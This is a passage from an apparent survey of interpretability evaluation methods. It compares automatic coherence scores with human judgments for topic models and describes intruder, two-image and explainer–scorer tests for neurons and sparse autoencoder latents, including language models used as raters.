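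Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing experiment with LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. D-VAE has a structure close to LDA's, and ETM builds its topics from word embeddings. They trained each model on about 28,500 Wikipedia articles and, separately, on about 273,000 *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 combinations of settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI. This left 50 topics per model and collection, or 300 in all. At least 15 people rated each topic, and about 26 did each word intrusion task. The surveys, including a pilot, cost $2,085 in total, which makes it harder to argue that human tests are too expensive for a paper that introduces a new model.

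D-VAE was clearly the best model by NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. On Wikipedia, with five words per topic, D-VAE averaged 0.256 and LDA averaged 0.156. The differences were much smaller in the human evaluations, where D-VAE did better on word intrusion but LDA did better on ratings. All the models had average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3, and people found between 70 and 80 per cent of the intruders.

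For single topics, the correlations of NPMI and C_v with people's judgments were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the task and the reference corpus. Hoyle and colleagues simulated a choice between two models by repeatedly drawing two sets of 50 topics from the 150 for a collection. They tested whether the two sets differed significantly in their automatic scores and in their human scores. In the best case, which used C_v and ratings, about a fifth of the significant differences in the automatic score corresponded to no meaningful difference in the human score. For NPMI, the share was between 31 and 48 per cent. So if a paper reports only a significant improvement in NPMI, there may be a one-in-three chance or worse that people would see no improvement.

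### Rare words and unfamiliar topics

Part of the explanation is that high-scoring topics tend to contain words people don't know. In the experiment by Hoyle and colleagues, the share of people who said they knew the words was lower for topics with higher automatic scores (a correlation of −0.29). People knew the words over 90 per cent of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70 per cent of the time for D-VAE. Some of the largest disagreements between NPMI and people look like this:

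| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers, amidships | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| continental_army, expedition, militia, frigate | 0.11 | 3.00 | 69% |
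| city, mayor, state, new_york, officials | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The topic with the highest NPMI consists of financial abbreviations that the *New York Times* prints close together. The third comes from the newspaper's property listings. NPMI correctly detects both patterns, but a reader who sees only the words may not recognise them. The words in the bottom three topics are plainly related but may rarely appear within ten words of each other, which would lower their NPMI.

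People may be wrong in some of these cases. D-VAE produced a topic about fungi with the words "spore", "basidia" and "hyphae". Raters who knew the words gave it an average of 2.6, compared with 2.1 from those who did not. A mycologist would presumably rate the topic highly, as NPMI does. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of people who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose and the automatic scores agreed better with human scores, with correlations of up to 0.59. Unfamiliar words explain only some of the disagreement, because even without those answers, at least one in six of the differences in the automatic scores did not appear in the human scores.

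### Optimising a proxy

Researchers use NPMI as a proxy for the quality they care about. Lau and colleagues validated it on models from 2009, which nobody had designed or selected to score well on it. Topics with a high NPMI in those models usually had related words, since nothing else was pushing the scores up.

Neural topic models changed this in two ways. Their developers tuned them for NPMI and published the versions that scored well. Many of the models also used word embeddings, which gave them direct access to what NPMI measures, because common methods of learning embeddings implicitly factorise a table of PMI values. Such a model could produce word lists with excellent scores without explaining the documents well. For example, it could replace common words with rare ones that are no more closely associated, which raises NPMI from 0.48 to 0.70 in the case of "album" and "basidia". Selecting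 for NPMI favours models that do this, even if nobody intends it.

Some of the new scores were also far above any in the 2014 study, so researchers were assuming that the relationship continued beyond the observed range. Hoyle and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

Their experiment does not isolate optimisation as the cause. They selected all three models, including LDA, by NPMI, and D-VAE might produce esoteric topics even without selection. A direct test would be to have people judge versions of the same model with increasing NPMI and see where their judgments stop improving. The correlation may also have dropped partly because almost all the models' topics were fairly good, which leaves less variation for any score to predict.

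A similar reversal has since appeared with C_v in Prouteau and colleagues' experiment on philosophy of science articles. Top2Vec had the highest C_v of the six models, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the lowest accuracy on word intrusion. BERTopic, which clusters document embeddings, had the second-lowest C_v, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest accuracy, 0.90. Only five annotators did the task, so the exact accuracies are uncertain, but the gap in accuracy between these two models is large.

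### Judging topics by their use

Even a score that perfectly predicted human ratings would evaluate only a topic's word list, but people who use topic models also read the documents. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, argue that researchers should test topics on the work that users do with them. In applied research, an expert typically labels each topic, then reads some of its documents to check that the label fits. Asking people whether they could label a topic is a poor substitute for having them do it, because people are bad at estimating their own performance.

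Doogan and Buntine fitted LDA and MetaLDA, a model designed for short texts, to tweets about Australian politics, using between 10 and 60 topics. Four experts tried to label every topic's word list, producing 3,120 answers. For 60 topics per model, two experts also read the 30 most representative tweets for each topic and agreed on a label for each set.

None of the automatic scores tested, including NPMI and C_v, correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic or with how closely their labels agreed. One LDA topic had the ninth-highest NPMI of 60 topics, but the experts could not label it. Its words were "red", "wear", "flag", "blue", "gold", "black", "tape", "tie", "green" and "iron". They probably score well because colour names often appear together, whatever the text is about.

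A topic can also have a clear label that is wrong for its documents. The experts labelled one topic "Gun control" based on the words "law", "bill", "power", "gun", "democracy" and "control", but its tweets were about the Foreign Interference Act. Tests that show people only the word list, such as word intrusion, cannot reveal this mistake.

The best model also depended on how the researchers averaged the scores. MetaLDA had a higher average NPMI than LDA when they counted only the best half of each model's topics, but a lower one when they counted all of them. This is probably because MetaLDA finds some very small topics that a user could ignore, while LDA's topics are all about the same size. The right average depends on whether the user plans to discard the bad topics.

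Doogan and Buntine found one encouraging result. When they computed NPMI from Australian news instead of Wikipedia, it correlated at 0.83 with how well word labels matched document labels, for the top quarter of LDA's topics. But that is only 15 topics, and they tested many combinations of scores, models and subsets, so a few strong correlations could have arisen by chance. The study also used only a few experts and one unusual kind of text. It makes a good case that coherence scores can fail completely in a specialised collection, but doesn't show how often they do.

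The obstacle to judging topics by use is that it takes even more human work than word intrusion. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, designed a version that people without special expertise can do:

1. Read a topic's 15 top words and seven of its documents, and write a label for the category they suggest.
2. Read seven other documents and rate how well each fits the category, from 1 to 5.
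3. Rank those seven documents by how well they represent it.

The score for a topic is the agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, between these answers and the topic model's estimates of how much of the topic each document contains. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings order every pair of items the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely.

The test used Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills from the US Congress, with eight topics from each of three models. LDA, then over twenty years old, did at least as well as BERTopic and a neural model. For several BERTopic topics the correlation was negative, meaning that people tended to prefer the documents the model scored lower. NPMI did not predict which topics did well. Its correlations with people's rankings of the topics were between −0.18 and 0.01.

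### Language models as raters

A language model can answer the same questions about a list of words as a person can, so it might score topics automatically without counting word pairs. *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT the 300 topics from the 2021 experiment, with instructions like those people had received. ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.44 for the best version of NPMI. Because people disagreed with each other, the highest correlation a score could reach was about 0.65.

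ChatGPT was less useful for finding intruders. It found 72.2 per cent of them, close to people's 71.2 per cent, but it succeeded and failed on different topics. Its correlation with people's success rates was only 0.36, slightly below NPMI's 0.40, against a ceiling of 0.64. Similar overall accuracy therefore does not show that a language model can replace people. A topic that is hard for people because they don't know the words may be easy for a model, and the model's success is then weak evidence of how people would read the topic.

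In *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, Tan and D'Souza (2025) ask a language model to list every word that does not fit a topic, instead of choosing one. They repeat the question five times and count a word as an outlier if the model lists it at least three times. This shows which words are at fault. To check the method, they add an unrelated word such as "Shakespeare" and see whether the model lists it. The check counts as a success even if the model also lists other words, so a model that listed every word would always pass. Word intrusion prevents this by allowing only one choice. The check is also easier than word intrusion, which takes its intruder from another topic in the same collection.

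Good ratings of word lists do not guarantee good topics either. Stammbach and colleagues fitted LDA with 20 different numbers of topics to a set of congressional bills that people had sorted into 21 categories. By ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists, 100 topics was best. They then had ChatGPT label the ten most typical documents of each topic and chose the model whose topics had the most uniform labels. That model had 20 topics, which was also the number that best matched the human categories. They had developed their prompts on the same bills, so the near-perfect match somewhat overstates how well the method works, but the result supports Doogan and Buntine's advice to look at documents.

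*LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the documents as well as the topics to score a topic model. A language model reads a document and suggests keywords, and the score is the overlap between these keywords and the words to which the topic model gives the highest probability for that document. A topic model can score well only if both its topics and its estimates of what each document contains are good. The method relies on the language model's keywords being the right ones.

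The most careful comparison with people is in the 2025 ProxAnn experiment, where language models did the same labelling, rating and ranking as the human annotators. To decide whether a model could replace a person, Hoyle and colleagues left out one annotator at a time and checked whether the model or that annotator agreed more closely with the rest. They gave the model a small advantage, as is usual in this test, because a model costs less. On single documents, the larger language models generally matched or beat the person left out, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, mostly did not.

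The language models were worse at ranking topics from best to worst. GPT-4o mini's rankings correlated with people's at 0.22 to 0.31, and almost no model exceeded 0.5 on any version of the task. A single person did about as well, because people hardly agreed with each other. One person's ranking correlated with the others' at 0.41 for the fit ratings on Wikipedia, but at only 0.09 for those on the bills. Matching one annotator is therefore a low standard, and several annotators would still give a much more reliable ranking. Replacing people with a single model also hides how much they disagree about a topic, and disagreement is one of the best signs that a topic is too broad or mixes several themes.

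Topic models that use SAE latents instead of words have no word lists from which to compute NPMI or C_v, so they need another kind of evaluation. *Model Directions, Not Words* introduces a "topic judge", a language model that is given two models' topics for a document and chooses the ones that describe it better. The judge consistently preferred the topics made from latents. But language models had also written the descriptions of those latents, so the judge may have preferred a familiar style of description.

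*Beyond Top Words* (Joh and Yu, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by comparing topics with categories that people had already assigned to the documents. Joh and Yu trained SAEs on messages from internet discussion groups and varied the number of latents that could be active on each document. Raising this number from 8 to 32 improved the match with the human categories from 0.56 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. But the share of latents with a description that reliably predicted their activity fell from 35 to 14 per cent, and the latents that improved the match often had no such description.

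## Asking people and language models to pick out activating examples

Researchers show people some of the inputs that activate a neuron or an SAE latent, then ask them to recognise another such input or spot one that does not belong. The inputs take the place of the word list that comes with a topic. As in word intrusion, every question has a right answer, and nobody has to describe the unit in words.

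### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, with similar words getting similar lists. The values in each position, or dimension, rank the whole vocabulary, so word intrusion works on a dimension with almost no changes. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a sparse autoencoder on two standard sets of embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, and turned their 300 dimensions into 1,000, most of which are inactive for any given word. They sampled 300 dimensions and mixed the top four words of each with an intruder, which came from the bottom half of that dimension and ranked near the top of another. Three people tried to pick out each intruder, and the majority's choice counted.

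People found 23 per cent of the intruders with the original GloVe embeddings and 26 per cent with word2vec, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. With the autoencoder's dimensions, they found 68 and 75 per cent. With an older method, from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), they found only 28 and 42 per cent. The autoencoder's results were an early sign that sparse autoencoders could produce interpretable dimensions from uninterpretable ones. Word intrusion became the de facto test for such dimensions, according to *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024).

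However, embeddings can score well on this test without being very useful. When Subramanian and colleagues used 2,000 or more dimensions, the dimensions became more interpretable, but the embeddings did much worse at tasks such as classifying text. In the extreme case, each word would have its own dimension. Every dimension would then be perfectly clear, but the embeddings would no longer record which words are similar.

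### Choosing between two images

Units in vision models respond to images. A convolutional network, a common type of vision model, computes many feature maps, which are grids with one number for each region of the image. Researchers usually treat the average over one grid as a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict the activity of such units:

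1. Show a person nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible.
2. Show two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. Ask which of the two also activates the unit strongly.

Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted to evaluate feature visualisation, a popular technique that adjusts the pixels of an image until the unit is as active as possible. It was unclear whether these synthetic images, though often striking, helped anyone understand the unit. As a baseline, the researchers used ordinary photographs as references in place of the synthetic images.

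Ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs, the baseline. They were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 per cent accuracy for synthetic references and 91 per cent for photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. Reducing the references to a single strongly activating image lowered accuracy to about 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs.

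Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen units with units hand-picked for looking especially interpretable, most of them from a well-known publication on feature visualisation. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that hand-picking was a minor concern. The evidence for this is weak, because the study had only ten participants and their accuracy with photographs was so close to the maximum that it left little room for improvement on the hand-picked units.

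The researchers chose the most extreme images to find out how well people could do at best. They say that participants' correct answers often surprised them, and that they don't know how participants reached those answers. A participant can therefore predict a unit's activity in this task without anyone knowing what the participant has understood.

Units with several meanings can also score highly on this task. If a unit responds equally to cat faces and cars, its nine reference images will almost certainly include both, so a person can match a new photograph of either to the references and score 100 per cent. The task measures whether examples are enough to predict a unit's strongest responses, not whether the unit has only one meaning.

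### Larger models and less extreme images

Larger networks have more units, so each unit might mix fewer features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, looked for this effect in nine vision models, ranging from GoogLeNet, the network in the 2020 experiment, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled images and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers tested 767 units, chosen at random within each model, and collected over 130,000 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 76,000 passed their quality checks, leaving answers from 30 people for each unit.

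With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on every model. Scores did not improve with more parameters or more training data, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthetic references were again less useful than photographs for every model tested with them. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more between models, so scale may still have a small benefit.

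The 80 per cent accuracy applies only to the most extreme images. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations, and correspondingly less extreme ones from the low end, but kept the same references. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The harder test would be unfair if a unit had a different meaning at lower activations. The researchers found no separate peaks in the distribution of activations that would suggest this, although a meaning can change gradually without producing a peak.

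Units that were easy to predict at extreme activations were not always easy to predict at lower ones. A score from a task that uses only extreme activations is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand a unit's ordinary activity.

### Success by elimination

People can also solve the two-image task by working out what the unit does not respond to. If the weakly activating references are full of corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other photograph is probably the right answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People would then have scored 50 per cent if the weakly activating references did not help, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50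 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32, two of the models from the 2023 study.

The shortcut was more useful on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32, which affects how the two models compare. People had originally scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. These scores are about 23 and 27 points above the new baselines, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But people could have gained at most 40 points on ResNet-50 and about 46 on ViT-B/32, so they achieved practically the same share of the possible gain on both models, a little under 60 per cent. The original three-point difference is therefore no reason to prefer either model.

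The researchers designed a replacement task that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. People see a feature's most activating images, with heatmaps that show where the feature is active in each, and a synthetic image. They then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image. The score is 50 if the activity at that point equals the image's average, and 100 if it is the highest in the image.

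Colin and colleagues used this task to compare SAE features from six vision models, choosing from the features that mattered most when the models classified a fixed set of images. The median score was 86 for a model trained on labelled images, and between 71 and 80 for four models of about the same size trained without such labels. One of the four, DINOv2, scored lowest, although people felt more confident describing its features than those of any other model, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor substitute for testing them.

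In the clicking task, a person could score well above 50 on features that usually respond to objects by always clicking on the main object in the image. Detecting this shortcut would require another control with uninformative references.

### Replacing people with an image comparison

Testing a whole network with people is too expensive. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. But the two-image task mostly requires comparing pictures, which a program can do.

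In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program choose whichever new photograph was more similar to one of the strongly activating references. Its choices matched people's moderately well for early layers of ResNet-50, where units tend to respond to features such as colours and edges. The match was weaker for later layers, probably because the similarity measure relied too much on fine visual detail.

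Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a better measure of similarity, DreamSim, which its developers had adjusted to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Their machine interpretability score estimates the probability that a person would choose correctly. For a new photograph q, let s⁺(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references and s⁻(q) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The program calculates

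D(q) = s⁺(q) − s⁻(q)

for both photographs and turns the difference into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [D(q⁺) − D(q⁻)]))

Here q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly, q⁻ is the other, and α is a constant that sets how quickly the probability rises with the difference. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then D is 0.20 for q⁺ and −0.10 for q⁻, a difference of 0.30. If α were 6, p would be about 0.86. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs. The researchers set α using 5 per cent of the units from the 2023 study.

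The score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for the averages of whole models. The single-unit correlation is close to the maximum possible, about 0.82, because each unit had only 30 answers and people's answers vary randomly. The researchers then used the score to pick 42 new units predicted to be very easy and 42 predicted to be very hard in each of two models. People were most accurate on the units predicted to be easy, less accurate on randomly chosen units and least accurate on those predicted to be hard. This is a stronger test than a correlation with existing data, because it could have shown that the score failed on new units.

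Without the need for human raters, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units from 835 models. Each model's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. However, even an untrained network scored above chance, so a score above 0.5 does not show that a unit represents something learned.

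The score predicts people's performance on the two-image task so well that it probably shares the task's weaknesses. The formula uses the weakly activating references, so the program can succeed by elimination, as people can. It can also match a photograph to either meaning of a mixed unit. This may explain why the researchers found no systematic difference between a vision model's original units and the latents of two kinds of SAE. If the main benefit of an SAE is that it separates meanings that a neuron mixes, a test that does not penalise mixing may not detect that benefit.

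### Finding the intruder among texts

Paulo and Belrose brought the odd-one-out format to the latents of SAEs trained on a language model. Showing single words would not work well, because many latents are active on several neighbouring tokens or depend on the context. Their test uses short passages instead:

1. Sort the latent's activating examples by strength, divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles, and draw four examples from one randomly chosen decile.
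2. Draw an intruder from the texts that activate other latents but not this one.
3. Limit each text to 32 tokens. Mark the tokens on which the latent is active, and mark a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. Show all five texts and ask which one is the intruder.

Taking all four examples from one decile makes it possible to measure how clear the latent's meaning is at each strength. People who see only top-activating examples learn nothing about the rest of the latent's activity. The intruder also has marked tokens, so people can't find it just by looking for the text without marks. The marks may still help them find it if the marked tokens in the other four texts are all the same word.

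The researchers tested 56 latents from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They themselves answered 10 to 20 questions about most latents. Their accuracy was 65 per cent overall, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and 78 per cent in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored over 80 per cent, and one in seven scored under 30 per cent. The clearest latents stayed clear even when weakly active, but accuracy on the others fell more steeply as activity decreased.

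Language models then did the same task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The ordinary correlations between each language model's accuracy and people's were:

| Language model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

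The agreement is impressive given how noisy the human scores are. If a person's true accuracy on a latent is 65 per cent, a score based on 15 questions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27 per cent of the intruders, so a low score can reflect a weak evaluator rather than an unclear latent.

The human results may not generalise. The only human raters were the researchers, who knew how SAEs work and what patterns to expect. They could not bias the answers as easily as they could bias a rating, because they still had to find the intruder, but other people might find fewer intruders. In a smaller check on 40 latents, two raters' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's but only 0.69 with the other's. These numbers are rough because each latent had only three to five questions. The language model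 the latents came from was also very small, and a larger model's latents might be more abstract.

People generally scored higher than the language models. Paulo and Belrose see this as an encouraging sign that the language models were not relying on complicated patterns that people cannot see. But the people answered many questions about the same latent and could remember earlier ones, while the language models had no memory of previous questions. The researchers shuffled the questions to reduce this advantage but could not remove it. Their conclusion may also not apply to today's language models, which are much more capable than the ones they tested.

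### A cheaper score from text embeddings

Asking a large language model about every latent is still expensive, so Paulo and Belrose also tried comparing the texts directly, much as the machine interpretability score compares images. A small model with 22 million parameters turns each text into an embedding. For a new text q, the program calculates

D(q) = average similarity to activating examples − average similarity to non-activating examples

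where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The latent's score is the probability that D is higher for a new activating text than for a new non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

This method, called example embedding scoring, is fast, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's accuracy on the intruder test. This is probably because an embedding summarises the whole text, while a latent may respond to one token. For example, if a latent is active on the word "because" in any context, the activating texts could be about football, tax and cooking. Their embeddings would have little in common, but a person would immediately notice the same marked word in all of them. There is also no reason to expect the small model to interpret the marks correctly. The image version has less of this problem because it applies to units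 that average their activity over the whole picture.

### Intruders from another activation level

In a variant of the intruder test, all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. This tests whether the latent's meaning changes with its strength. If the latent only detects whether something is present, examples from different deciles should look alike, and evaluators should do no better than chance. If its activation measures a degree, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than close ones, and the intruder should be equally easy to spot whether it activates the latent more strongly or more weakly than the other texts.

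Paulo and Belrose ran this test with Llama 3.1 70B, and the results fit neither description. The model found a weak intruder among four of the strongest examples 51 per cent of the time, but a strong intruder among weak examples only about 13 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that most latents cannot be simple detectors of a single feature.

The result may be lopsided because strong examples resemble each other and weak ones do not. A weak example then stands out among strong ones, but a strong example among four varied weak ones may look the most typical, so the evaluator picks one of the others. This explanation would fit the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, where nearly all of the strong activity was on Arabic script but much of the weak activity was not.

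### What a pass leaves open

The intruder test does not need a written explanation, so a badly written one cannot lower a latent's score. This matters because intruder scores and explanation-based scores do not always match. On the same 56 latents, people's accuracy on the intruder test had a correlation of 0.69 with one explanation-based score and 0.50 with another.

A good score on the intruder test does not mean that a latent has only one meaning. Suppose that a latent is active on two unrelated things, recipes and football reports, equally often. Suppose also that the evaluator recognises both themes and always picks a text that has no partner, choosing at random if there are several. The four activating examples can then divide in three ways:

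| Activating examples | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All four on one theme | 1/8 | 1 |
| Three on one theme, one on the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two on each theme | 3/8 | 1 |

When there are two activating texts on each theme, the intruder is still easy to find, because no other text shares its theme. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 1/4 + 3/8, or 75 per cent, which is higher than the average in the human experiment. With three equally common themes, it would be 56 per cent. Unlike the two-image task, this test penalises mixed latents, but only slightly.

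A pass also does not show which shared property the evaluator noticed. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the intruder test on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. Each example showed a stretch of a protein's chain of amino acids, with the activating amino acids marked. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 141 latents, and 17 passed by reaching an accuracy of at least 50 per cent.

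The researchers then replaced the language model with a rule that compared only which amino acids were marked. The rule found 36 per cent of the intruders, slightly more than the language model's 34 per cent, and 16 of the 17 latents also passed under the rule. Most latents could therefore pass just because the same amino acid kept appearing. That is a real pattern, but a biologist would want to know whether a latent responds to an amino acid everywhere or only where it has a particular function.

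The same problem could arise in text. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only when the word refers to a financial institution. An evaluator could find the intruder just by seeing that "bank" is marked in the other four examples, without noticing that the word always has the same sense. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that share the obvious property of the other examples. For this latent, the intruder could be a passage about a river with "bank" marked.

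Failing the test does not prove that a latent is meaningless either. For one of the protein latents, the intruders were identified only 42 per cent of the time, below the threshold, yet known zinc-binding sites were heavily over-represented among the places where it was active. When researchers test thousands of latents with only a few questions each, some meaningless ones will also pass by luck.

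The test also does not measure sensitivity, because every example that is supposed to fit comes from the latent's own activity. One latent that passed was active on the amino acid histidine when it was part of a certain three-amino-acid pattern. The pattern occurred 23 times in the proteins the researchers examined, but the latent was active for only nine of those occurrences. An evaluator who sees only activating examples and unrelated intruders cannot discover the other 14. The test also does not show whether Boltz-1 uses this latent to predict a protein's structure. Finding out would require changing the latent's activity and observing the effect on the prediction.

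## Scoring written explanations of features

The intruder test does not produce a written explanation of a latent. Researchers who search through many latents need such explanations and some idea of which ones to trust. Usually, a language model called the explainer reads some examples that activate a neuron or latent and writes a short explanation. A language model called the scorer then uses the explanation to predict the unit's activity on examples the explainer has not seen. More accurate predictions give the explanation a higher score. Most published interpretability scores for neurons and latents come from some version of this procedure.

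### Explainer and scorer

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to explain neurons and to score the explanations. The explainer saw passages with the neuron's activation next to each token, and the scorer predicted the activation on every token of other passages from the explanation. Their employer, OpenAI, released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2.

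OpenAI wrote in its announcement, reposted by AI Singapore in 2024, that the vast majority of the explanations scored badly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how active the neuron was on them. The neuron was the same, so the score depends on the explainer as well as the neuron. It also depends on the scorer, which may misapply a good explanation.

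*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, includes the prompts for a recent version of the procedure. The explainer receives 15 short passages with the activating tokens marked and must summarise them in a sentence of at most 30 words. For one latent, the marked tokens included "round" in a description of a bowl (activation 55.5) and "cylindrical" in a description of a tube (activation 16.75). The explanation was that the latent responds to words for round or circular shapes.

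The scorer then gets this explanation and 15 new passages, and lists the ones on which it predicts the latent will be active. Five passages clearly fit, including one about the circular structure of a crater and one about a drawing with two big round holes. Another uses "round" in a different sense, for the eleventh round of a racing series. The explanation doesn't settle whether the latent is active there, so the scorer has to guess. The other nine are about things like politics, trading and American football, and are easy to reject.

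### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

Bills and colleagues' test is called simulation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced detection and fuzzing as alternatives that need less compute. Purity is an older idea from cluster evaluation, where it means the share of a cluster's members that belong to the same class.

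| Test | What the scorer sees | What it must say | Usual score | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | How active the unit is on each token | Correlation with the true activations | 0 |
| Detection | Passages, only some of which activate the unit | Which ones activate it | Share of correct answers | 50% if half of them do |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some tokens marked | Whether the unit is active on the marked tokens | Share of correct answers | 50% if half of the markings are right |
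| Purity | Activating passages only | Whether each one fits the explanation | Share that fit | The share of all passages that fit |

In simulation, the score compares the true activations a with the predictions p over all the tokens:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² ]

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose that a neuron's activations on "The chef baked fresh bread" are 0, 2, 6, 0 and 10. A scorer with the explanation "baking" might predict 0, 0, 5, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.98. With the explanation "nouns about food", it might predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 8, for a correlation of 0.51. Doubling all the predictions would not change either result, because correlation ignores scale.

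Simulation is the most demanding of these tests and takes the most compute. Testing a unit on ten passages of 64 tokens takes 640 predictions, compared with ten for detection or fuzzing. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has about 300,000 neurons, so testing them all by simulation would take almost 200 million predictions. The scorer has to read the passages in every test, so detection and fuzzing reduce total compute by less than the 64-fold difference in predictions, but the reduction is still large.

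Detection tests explanations only on whole passages, so an explanation can score well without identifying what the unit responds to. For example, a latent might be active on the quantities in recipes, such as "200" in "200 grams of flour". Given the explanation "cooking recipes", a scorer would pick out the activating passages almost perfectly. Fuzzing would reveal the problem, because "cooking recipes" fits a recipe with "flour" marked as well as it fits one with "200" marked, and the scorer could only guess which marking is right.

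Jin and colleagues score detection by the share of correct predictions, so the score a scorer can get by guessing depends on how many of the passages activate the latent. If 5 of 15 do, as seems to be the case in their printed example, a scorer that answers "none" every time gets 0.67. Most of the SAE designs they tested averaged between 0.91 and 0.93. One unusual design, in which latents can also be negative, averaged only 0.68. If the mix of passages was similar, that is about what a scorer would get without reading them.

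A scorer can also rate its confidence. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts. They gave the explainer, GPT-4o, the five abstracts that activated a latent most strongly and some that did not activate it. The scorer, the cheaper GPT-4o mini, then rated three activating and three non-activating abstracts, one at a time, from −1 (certainly inactive) to 1 (certainly active). The score was the correlation between these ratings and whether the latent was active. The median score ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for the astronomy SAEs and from 0.65 to 0.71 for the computer science SAEs.

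O'Neill and colleagues used only six abstracts per latent to save money. This is enough to compare averages over thousands of latents, but not to judge a single latent. Even if the ratings were unrelated to the truth, the correlation for a latent would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Smaller SAEs scored higher, probably because their latents represented broader subjects that are easier to describe. A higher average therefore doesn't mean an SAE has found more of what the embeddings contain.

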